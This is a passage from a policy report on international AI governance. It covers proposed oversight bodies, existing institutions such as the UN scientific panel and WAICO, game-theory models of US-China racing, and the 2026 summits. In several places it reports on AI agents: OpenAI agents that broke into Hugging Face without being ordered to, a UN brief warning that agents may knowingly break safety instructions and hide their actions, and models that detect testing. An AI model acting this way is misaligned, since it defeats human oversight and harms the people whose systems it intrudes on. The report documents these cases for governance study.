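Rival companies will accept the same evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. But all four are American, and a body that served both the United States and China would have to convince each government that it was not working for the other.

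A safety body's staff would first need to know what to test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague to verify. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to concentrate on producing evidence, as scientists do, before they audit anything. If she is right, a body that began by issuing certificates would be certifying compliance with standards that might not make anyone safer. It could begin with research instead, using experts on loan from national institutes, because hiring them from the companies might weaken the companies' own safety teams.

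Cotra also wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that other scientists can tell a good evaluator from a lenient one. METR tried to do this when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It published its methods but not the prompts or code it used, so outsiders could question its reasoning but not repeat the analysis exactly. An international body would also have to keep some test questions secret, or developers could train their models to pass them.

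The body would hold other secrets that attackers would try to steal. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that thieves had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they got nothing sensitive either time. An international body would face more capable attackers, including its own members' intelligence services. The best protection is to hold as little as possible, for example by testing models in trusted clusters and never keeping a copy of the weights.

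Members would want staff from both sides, but balance alone does not produce agreement. After the Korean War, each side chose two of the four countries on the commission that was supposed to check for new troops and weapons. Its members often split evenly, and in 1956 the UN Command ended the commission's inspections in South Korea. Mixed teams would probably do better if they followed a procedure that left little to opinion, such as repeating a training run and comparing the results.

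Money can also give one member too much influence. When the United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, in 2011, UNESCO lost 22% of its budget. One proposal in *International AI Institutions* would have all companies that make or use generative AI pay for the body, with no conditions attached. That would spread the cost, but the body would then depend on the industry it supervised. The companies should therefore pay by a fixed formula that they cannot renegotiate after a bad report.

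The voting rules could vary by decision. Consensus might suit changes to the treaty, and would let any one country on a 15-member board block them. A two-thirds rule might suit new standards, which would then need ten votes, so six countries could block them. For inspections, the board could copy the chemical treaty, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the board, here 12 countries, vote to stop it. The board should not vote on test results, because a government that could outvote the testers would have little reason to fear them.

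### Neutral hosts and go-betweens

A smaller country could host the body, supply its inspectors or carry messages between the great powers. One early proposal in the review was for a neutral host, to limit political conflict. But the host controls who may enter the country, which can disrupt the body's work. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate from New York to Geneva so that he could speak. An AI body would also need a secure data centre. If the centre used American chips, the United States would have some control over the body's work wherever it was based.

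South Korea, Singapore and India are all plausible candidates, for different reasons.

South Korea has the strongest chip industry of the three, and it hosted an AI safety summit in 2024. Its engineers could help certify chips and monitoring equipment. But it is a military ally of the United States, so China might not accept its verdict on an American company. It also earns a lot from selling memory chips, and a strict limit on compute could reduce those sales.

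Singapore would make a better meeting place. It has close ties with both the United States and China, and in 2025 it brought together researchers from those countries and elsewhere to agree on priorities for AI safety research. It is acceptable as a host because it is too small to threaten anyone, but for the same reason it could do little if a great power ignored the body's findings.

India could speak for many countries that have no frontier company, and it hosted the AI summit of February 2026. A body with India on its board would look less like a club of rich countries. But Indian and Chinese soldiers died in a clash on their disputed border in 2020, so India would be a poor choice as the sole judge of Chinese compliance. A team from all three countries would be harder for either power to dismiss.

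Neutral countries can help monitor an agreement only if both sides want them to. In 1986 India and five other countries offered to monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union welcomed the offer, but the United States did not take it up. Two years later the two countries held their Joint Verification Experiment without a neutral country's help. The United States and China might also prefer to inspect each other, and smaller countries would then have to rely on whatever information the two chose to share.

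### Slowness and concentrated power

Even a body that everyone trusted might develop too slowly to keep up with AI. The IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and gained the Additional Protocol only in 1997. Belfield finds this history encouraging because it shows that a modest agency can grow into a strong one. But AI changes much faster than reactors did, as the jump in AISI's hacking results between April and December 2026 showed. If an agency took four years to agree on a test, every new model would probably already have the abilities it was testing for.

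A body with many members may take years to agree on rules weak enough for every member to accept. A few countries with capable safety institutes could start sooner by running joint tests and sharing incident reports, neither of which needs a treaty. Others could join once the methods worked. Countries that join later may resent rules they had no part in writing, so the founders would have to leave some rules open to change.

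A fast and powerful body could also centralize control over frontier AI, which some critics in the review argue would mostly benefit the companies already ahead and anyone willing to steal their models. The danger is greatest in proposals that give one body many jobs. One such proposal, by Miotti, would make a single international laboratory the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and would let it decide when its discoveries were safe to share. Whoever controlled that laboratory would have no competitor, and few outsiders could check its work.

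Jurisdictional certification leaves more power with national regulators, but the certifying body could still close foreign markets to an entire country. Before that happened, governments would want a right to appeal to judges who had taken no part in the audit. But a country hiding a dangerous training run could finish it during the appeal. The body could therefore suspend chip deliveries immediately and delay wider trade restrictions until after the appeal. A wrongly accused country would then lose a few months of new chips, but its exporters could keep selling abroad.

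## The international AI bodies that exist

Governments have not given any international body powers like these over AI, but since 2023 they have set up several weaker ones. Most of them write reports or compare tests. There is also a human rights treaty, and an organisation founded in Shanghai in July 2026 that mainly promises access to technology.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding treaty on the subject. Countries outside Europe can join, and the signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China.

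The Convention was probably not yet in force in late August 2026. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU, which is not a member, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). A month later, Albania became the 21st signatory, according to the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no ratification by Canada, Israel or Japan. In late August, Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, wrote that nobody had ratified the Convention. He had missed the EU's ratification, but he is unlikely to have missed four more.

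Article 3, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), sets stricter rules for public bodies than for private companies. A party must apply the Convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it may apply the same rules or address the risks by "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it chooses. The United States pushed for this flexibility during the negotiations.

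A party does not have to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. The Convention does not cover national defence at all. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights.

Suppose a company trains a frontier model and sells it to a welfare ministry, an insurer and an intelligence agency. The ministry must follow the Convention when it uses the model to decide benefit claims. The insurer's duties depend on what its government declared, and the agency is normally exempt. The training run is also exempt because the model is not yet available for use, so a country could comply fully while a laboratory on its territory trained a model of any size.

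Parties must report on their actions to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. They must also set up domestic oversight and consider whether to ban particular uses of AI. The Convention provides no inspectors or penalties. In October the Council of Europe signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights and AI, but this voluntary partnership does not extend the treaty to private firms.

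### The network of safety institutes

Ten governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link their AI safety institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. China has a counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but does not belong to the network.

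The network is based on a political commitment and cannot give orders to its members or to companies. Its members have very unequal resources. Britain's AISI had about £66 million a year in 2025, more than some other members could expect to receive in a decade. At the San Francisco meeting, governments and foundations pledged over $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

The network's main results are three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, in November 2024. The test measured the model's academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it made things up when it was supposed to answer only from a given text.

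The laboratories found that scores changed with small differences in method and with the techniques hosts use to run a model more cheaply. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so many hosts round them to 8 bits to halve the size. As a result, two laboratories can be testing slightly different models while believing they are the same.

Singapore's institute led the second test, with participants from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. It covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to make the models reveal private information, infringe copyright, or help with violent or non-violent crime. Some prompts included jailbreaks.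 Another AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers checked its grades.

The models' safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, and they held up worst against jailbreaks. The AI grader was also less reliable in some languages than in others. Some of the variation came from the testers. A literal translation could turn a dangerous request into an odd one, and the human reviewers needed clearer instructions on what counted as an acceptable answer. The models might therefore look safer in one language only because its reviewers were more lenient.

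The test used more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, or about 600 per language, which leaves only about 120 per language for each of the five types of harm. If a model handles 90% of 120 prompts safely, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.054). A small gap between Malay and Korean on privacy, for example, could easily be due to chance. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

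The same group ran the third test in 2025, on AI agents, which act on a computer as well as answering questions. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the work on hacking. The participants used public sets of tasks and focused on how to run such tests, because they thought it too early to draw conclusions from the scores.

These differences would matter a great deal under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let institutes order a pause. Suppose a model may comply with no more than 10% of dangerous requests. If one institute measures 8% and another 12%, the first will let development continue and the second will stop it. The joint tests are the best preparation so far for avoiding such conflicts, and they have already exposed several causes of disagreement, though mostly with open models.

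The institutes depend on companies and those companies' governments for access to closed models. The United States helped lead the first joint test but is not listed as a participant in the next two. The network's founding statement does not prevent a member from cutting off another member's access to models, as the US government briefly did to AISI in the autumn.

### Scientists' reports and the Singapore Consensus

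Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, and the British government provides its secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 contributing experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, but the writers decide the report's content. China nominated an adviser to the second edition, which the United States declined to support.

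The report summarises research on general-purpose AI and its risks, and makes no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition found that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes it harder to predict from a test how they will behave in use. It also described a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. AISI's Zero Energy results went well beyond that ten months later. Two shorter updates came out between editions in late 2025, because an annual report dates quickly.

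The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a document with no organisation behind it. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to work on it, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They divided safety research into three problems: how to assess a system's risks, how to build a system that reliably does what its makers specify, and how to monitor and stop a system once it is running.

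The participants also looked for work that rivals would gain from sharing. Aircraft makers compete for customers but exchange information about crashes, because an accident involving any airliner scares passengers away from all of them. AI developers might similarly share ways to detect dangerous behaviour or verify an agreement, while keeping the methods that make their models more capable. The two are hard to separate, since a better way to make a model follow instructions also makes it a better product. The meeting showed that American and Chinese experts can agree on what they don't know, but the scientists attended as individuals, so their agreement committed no government or company to pay for any of the research.

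### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel to assess evidence about AI and an annual meeting where governments can discuss it. The Assembly approved the panel's proposed members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all regions, who serve as individuals. Yoshua Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. Its mandate excludes military AI and does not allow it to tell governments what to do, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). UN officials provide support but cannot review or veto the findings. The panel works from existing research and has no right to demand data from companies.

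The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026. It covers seven subjects, from the economy to child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear. The experts finished the report in three months, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

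The panel's annual schedule will be a problem if its own estimates are right. It estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months (The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026)). Its next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027. In the ten months between the two reports, complexity would grow by a factor of 2.7 (2^(10/7)) to 5.7 (2^(10/4)).

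The panel works around this by publishing shorter briefs. It published the first on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The brief concludes that the incident combined three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that let it do so. The panel accepts that OpenAI had neglected basic security precautions, but it is more worried that current training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. That is unusually direct for a UN body whose members were appointed less than a year earlier.

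Salvaggio (2026) questions the panel's neutrality in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objecting that its definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the models. Governments often copy such definitions into law, so the wording could make it harder to hold a developer responsible. He concedes that elsewhere in its report the panel blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. A treaty would need to name who must comply, whatever definition of AI it used.

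The annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis. The Dialogue can't adopt binding rules. Its value is that every UN member can take part, whereas the G7 and the network of institutes choose their members.

The governments in Geneva disagreed about basic aims. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules based on human rights law, but a joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Japan's and Türkiye's statements didn't either, so the division was not simply between democracies and autocracies. EJIL: Talk! also finds very little in the statements about where governments should deal with AI's risks to peace and security. Access to AI came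 up repeatedly, and the analysis considers it the subject most likely to produce commitments. This is a discouraging start for a treaty to limit frontier AI, although the interest in access fits the idea of offering it in return for joining.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Access is also the main purpose of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. António Guterres attended, and the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental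 AI cooperation organization* (2026).

WAICO needs three ratifications to begin work. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reported four days later that China was the first to ratify it, that founding members had risen to 38, and that preparations for full operation were continuing.

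The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO's tasks include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, supporting open-source work and aligning national rules and technical standards. One of its stated purposes is to address AI's risks jointly, but the functions Magliveras lists do not include model testing or inspection.

WAICO will have a secretariat in Shanghai and a council of all members that makes the decisions. Two thirds of the members must attend, and if they can't reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can decide. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 votes would be enough if all 20 voted. With only three members, two could decide for the organisation, and Magliveras warns that WAICO could then become little more than a bilateral arrangement. The risk will fade if other signatories follow China soon, and the low threshold lets the organisation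 start without waiting for all of them.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which groups countries into classes and has a special class for the poorest. WAICO may also earn money from joint projects and accept it from companies and individuals, if the council approves and the money does not distort its aims. Funding from Chinese AI companies could create a conflict of interest, because WAICO recommends standards and suppliers. Any member can leave with a year's notice.

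WAICO has not produced results yet, so it is too early to say whether it will mainly help poorer countries, mainly sell them Chinese technology, or do both. Magliveras thinks its promoters are mainly interested in Asia, Africa and perhaps Latin America, and that many Western states will never join. He also argues that it could issue binding rules while the UN only talks. However, the tasks in its agreement mostly concern cooperation and alignment, and members that joined for cheaper AI might not readily accept binding rules.

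### Overlapping and rival groups

Some overlap between the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel is useful. The report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose models, while the panel also covers AI's benefits and has members appointed by the whole General Assembly. A government that dismisses a report with a British secretariat may accept one from the UN. But Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, and both draw on much the same research, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent bodies would be.

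Having several bodies also means that one government's objection does not stop all their work. The United States opposed the UN panel's members and withdrew its support from the International AI Safety Report, but the panel still published and the report still came out. But a government can also choose the body that requires the least of it, and attending them all is difficult for a country with only a handful of AI specialists. In July 2026 the same few officials would have had to prepare for meetings in Geneva and, ten days later, in Shanghai.

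The two groups' memberships still overlap. Kenya belongs to both the network of institutes and WAICO, and could carry testing methods from one to the other. Kazakhstan is in both WAICO and Pax Silica, and could be pressed to choose between them if the United States enforces its draft rule against competing initiatives.

Rival standards would do more lasting damage than rival meetings. Suppose both groups adopted a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP but counted differently, and a developer trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP on text and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The model would be below the threshold for a group that counted only the first stage, but above it, at 1.2 × 10^26, for a group that counted both. Each country could honestly report that it was complying, and inspectors would have no agreed figure to check. The groups could avoid this by settling such definitions in a forum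 where both are represented, even if they agree on nothing else. One possible forum is the International Organization for Standardization, which already publishes voluntary AI standards and whose members include American and Chinese standards bodies.

### The jobs that nobody holds

| Body | Assessing science | Setting standards | Testing | Inspecting | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | No | Legal principles | No | No | Reports by parties, no penalties |
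| Network of institutes | Research on testing | Shared test methods | Yes, where developers allow it or weights are open | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| UN scientific panel | Yes, except military AI | No | No | No | No |
| Global Dialogue | No | Discussion only | No | No | No |
| WAICO | No | Planned | No | No | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Research priorities | No | No | No | No |

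No international body has the right to count chips, enter a data centre or check what a developer is training, so a government that wanted to know whether another was honouring a compute limit would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies. No body enforces AI rules worldwide either. The European Commission comes closest. Under the AI Act, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Its authority covers only models offered in the EU's 27 countries and excludes military ones.

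Existing bodies only partly cover testing. The institutes have the staff and methods, but they cannot compel developers to give them access to closed models, and none of them can expect access to those held by Chinese companies.

None of these bodies could easily take on inspection in its current form. The UN panel would need a new mandate from the General Assembly, and it has scientists but no laboratories. WAICO's council may set up subsidiary bodies, but American companies would be unlikely to admit inspectors from a Shanghai-based organisation that their own government has not joined. The institutes are the best source of trained staff, but their network would have to admit China or work with Chinese institutes under a separate agreement. An inspectorate would therefore need a new legal basis, and the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI chips, would both have to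 accept it.

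## Whether the United States and China would accept limits

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to accept binding limits on its own frontier AI developers. The limits each might accept depend partly on what it expects the other to do, and game theory offers a simple way to analyze that choice.

### When racing is the best choice

Suppose each government makes a single choice, either to race by letting its developers train the most powerful models they can, or to hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one races, it gains 10 from its lead and the other loses 20. If both race, neither gets ahead and each loses 5 through expense and tension. These numbers are illustrative. The American score comes first in each cell.

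| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 0, 0 | −20, 10 |
| United States races | 10, −20 | −5, −5 |

*The Selfish Moratorium* identifies the *prisoner's dilemma* as the usual argument against a pause. In this dilemma, the United States does better by racing whether China holds back (a payoff of 10 instead of 0) or races (−5 instead of −20). China faces the same choice, so both race and end up with −5, although both would have preferred 0.

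Now suppose that a race can also end in a disaster, such as losing control of a superintelligence, that takes 100 points from each country's score. The chance of this is 15% if only one country races and 25% if both hurry to beat each other. On average, each country's score therefore falls by 15 points if one races and by 25 if both do.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 0, 0 | −35, −5 |
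| United States races | −5, −35 | −30, −30 |

The United States now prefers to hold back if China does (0 instead of −5), but to race if China races (−30 instead of −35). Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. In *Fortune* (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong compared the AI rivalry to a stag hunt. The game has two stable outcomes, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that both players prefer the cooperative one if each can be sure of the other.

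The more a government fears the technology, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will hold back. In this example, a country that holds back is 5 better off than if it raced when its rival also holds back, and 5 worse off when its rival races, so it needs to think its rival is more likely than not to hold back. If it put the danger at 11% with one country racing and 21% with both, it would need to be more than 83% confident. At 20% and 30%, it would need to be only a little over 33% confident. A government that fears the technology more can therefore accept weaker inspections.

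A government that put the risk of disaster at only 5% if one country raced and 15% if both did would race whatever its rival did. The rival would then race too, even if it was more alarmed, because holding back alone would be worse, so one unconvinced government is enough to prevent an agreement. But if the risk were more than 30% with both countries racing, and still 15% with one, holding back would be the better choice even against a country that raced.

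RAND has similarly modelled the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks. Because governments act on their own estimates, new evidence about AI can change the trade-off even if the technology stays the same.

### Whether restraint is rational

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. The article appeared in the legal journal Just Security two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), published the next day, they add that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models.

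In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, neither country would choose restraint, so restraint is rational for each only if their situation is closer to a stag hunt. Even then, a government needs good evidence that its rival is holding back. Wagman (2026) makes the same point in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* and argues that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could replace trust.

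The most important assumption is that both governments fear what their own models might do. A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten the country that built it as well as everyone else, which makes racing less attractive. But if a government's main worry is being hacked by its rival's models, falling behind does more harm and leading is worth more, which makes the game more like a prisoner's dilemma again. Much of the clearest evidence from 2026 concerns hacking, including the Zero Energy test. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July supports Martin and Kelly better, because nobody at OpenAI had ordered it.

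Their second assumption, that inspectors can verify limits, is more plausible for a limit near today's frontier than for one as low as MIRI's, so their conclusion is more convincing for the higher limit.

Who makes the choice also matters. The game models each country as one careful player, but American frontier developers are private companies that compete with each other and answer to investors. A president may care more about gains while in office than about a disaster afterward.

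Countries can sometimes cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without any shared danger, if they play it repeatedly. With the scores in the first table, a country that cheats gains 10 once, then loses 5 in every later round because its rival races too. Cheating leaves the country worse off overall if it expects more than two further rounds. This helps explain why trade agreements survive, but it gives little reason to expect cooperation on superintelligence. A government that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead does not expect a later round in which its rival could punish it.

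Fear of attack is another reason to hold back. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that rivals who see American AI as a severe threat may take extreme preventive action, even if the threat is not real. They suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries. In the first table, an expected loss of more than 10 from such an attack would make racing alone a bad choice, even with no risk of losing control. This reasoning applies mainly to the leading country, which has the most to gain from racing.

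### The Beijing and Washington summits

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before these meetings, official talks on AI safety had stopped for about two years, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026).

The Beijing summit produced boards to manage trade and investment, but on AI it led mainly to further discussion. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says that Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model gave momentum to talks about an AI safety protocol. She says that China at first treated reports of the model's abilities as American hype, but then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and deny China access, leaving Chinese networks exposed. If she is right, China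 came to the talks partly because it feared being behind, which is a less stable reason for restraint than fear of its own models.

In September, American and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's subsequent state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). These are political commitments, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

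ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the slightly different texts that the two governments published. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in November". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the name "super intelligence", but the Chinese text did not use it. The difference is harmless here, but in a treaty, a disagreement about what a term covers could decide which models the limits applied to.

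Neither text defines what counts as an incident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the United States, has said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. For example, it is unclear whether the United States would have had to warn China about the Hugging Face break-in, or whether only an attack on a Chinese company would require a warning.

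The 1963 agreement that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow specified the cable route and the teleprinters. But good equipment does not ensure that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An agreement on an AI channel would need to require both sides to answer calls as well as give warnings.

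Even so, the channel could be useful long before any treaty. Babic and Wong count preventing mistakes, such as overestimating the threat from the other side, among the gains the two countries can make together. A warning that a model had escaped its developer's control could keep the other government from mistaking the model's actions for a deliberate attack. Neither country would have to reduce its AI training to benefit.

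### Shenzhen and what comes next

On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he presented the Shenzhen meeting as a way to advance the dialogue.

The leaders met there for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced an understanding on military AI in a television interview the next day. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and at another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover an air-defence system that has to fire within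 seconds, but the second probably would not.

The meaning of human involvement is also unclear. An officer could approve every target, or approve a plan once and leave the rest to software. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The new understanding seems broader, but the public evidence for it is much weaker. The new understanding would also leave both countries free to train models of any size.

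| Commitment | Public source | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Texts from both governments, September | Agenda and regular schedule |
| Incident channel | Texts from both governments, September | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel, what follows an alert |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent, 10 November | Which tests, and how much detail |
| Human role in military decisions | Bessent, 20 November | Which decisions, what kind of involvement, how to check |

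It is doubtful whether the November round of the dialogue took place. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November, and by 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened. Officials may have treated the leaders' meeting as a substitute, or met without saying so.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting is about tariffs, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks both governments may prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm goods. AI could therefore get little attention in Miami.

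Thorbecke argues that the United States and China should keep AI safety talks separate from their economic competition, so that neither side uses AI's risks as a bargaining chip. So far the two governments have done the opposite, holding their first dialogue within the trade consultations. This puts AI on the agenda of meetings that senior officials already attend, but a dispute over tariffs could end the safety talks too.

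The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a halt to developing superintelligence might have to last for decades.

### What the United States wants

The Trump administration opposes international rules for AI. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China supported multilateral oversight. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that the two countries held roughly the opposite positions two years earlier. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety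 cooperation* (2026).

The United States is reluctant to accept limits mainly because it wants to keep its lead. In September, when Trump agreed to the incident channel, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent calls that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This reasoning turns the game between the two countries into a prisoner's dilemma, because the danger he describes comes from Chinese models rather than American ones.

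The administration does accept some checks at home. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

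The accord could make a later treaty easier, because American companies would already be used to auditors and have records to show them. But it sets no limit on what the companies may train. China also cannot use it as assurance, because a company could withdraw from its voluntary commitment without breaking a promise to another country, and the auditors would report to Americans.

The United States is also trying to slow China down without promising anything in return. Earlier in the year, it relaxed its export controls to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip that remains the best China can buy with a licence. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened controls on more advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

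If these controls work, they reduce American interest in a treaty by making the race look easier to win. Bessent says that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". But the controls also give Washington something to offer, since it could relax them in return for limits that inspectors could check. That offer may be worth less than it seems. DigiChina's contributors say Beijing held up H200 purchases because some officials feared becoming dependent on American chips, and Bessent reports few orders.

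Even a president who wanted a treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate, or 67 if all 100 senators voted. The president could sign an executive agreement without the Senate's approval, but a successor could abandon it just as easily. China would have good reason to ask for something more durable before it gave up a frontier AI programme.

### What China wants

Chinese leaders speak much more favourably about international control than American leaders do. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. In September the foreign ministry said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has also founded its own organisation in Shanghai.

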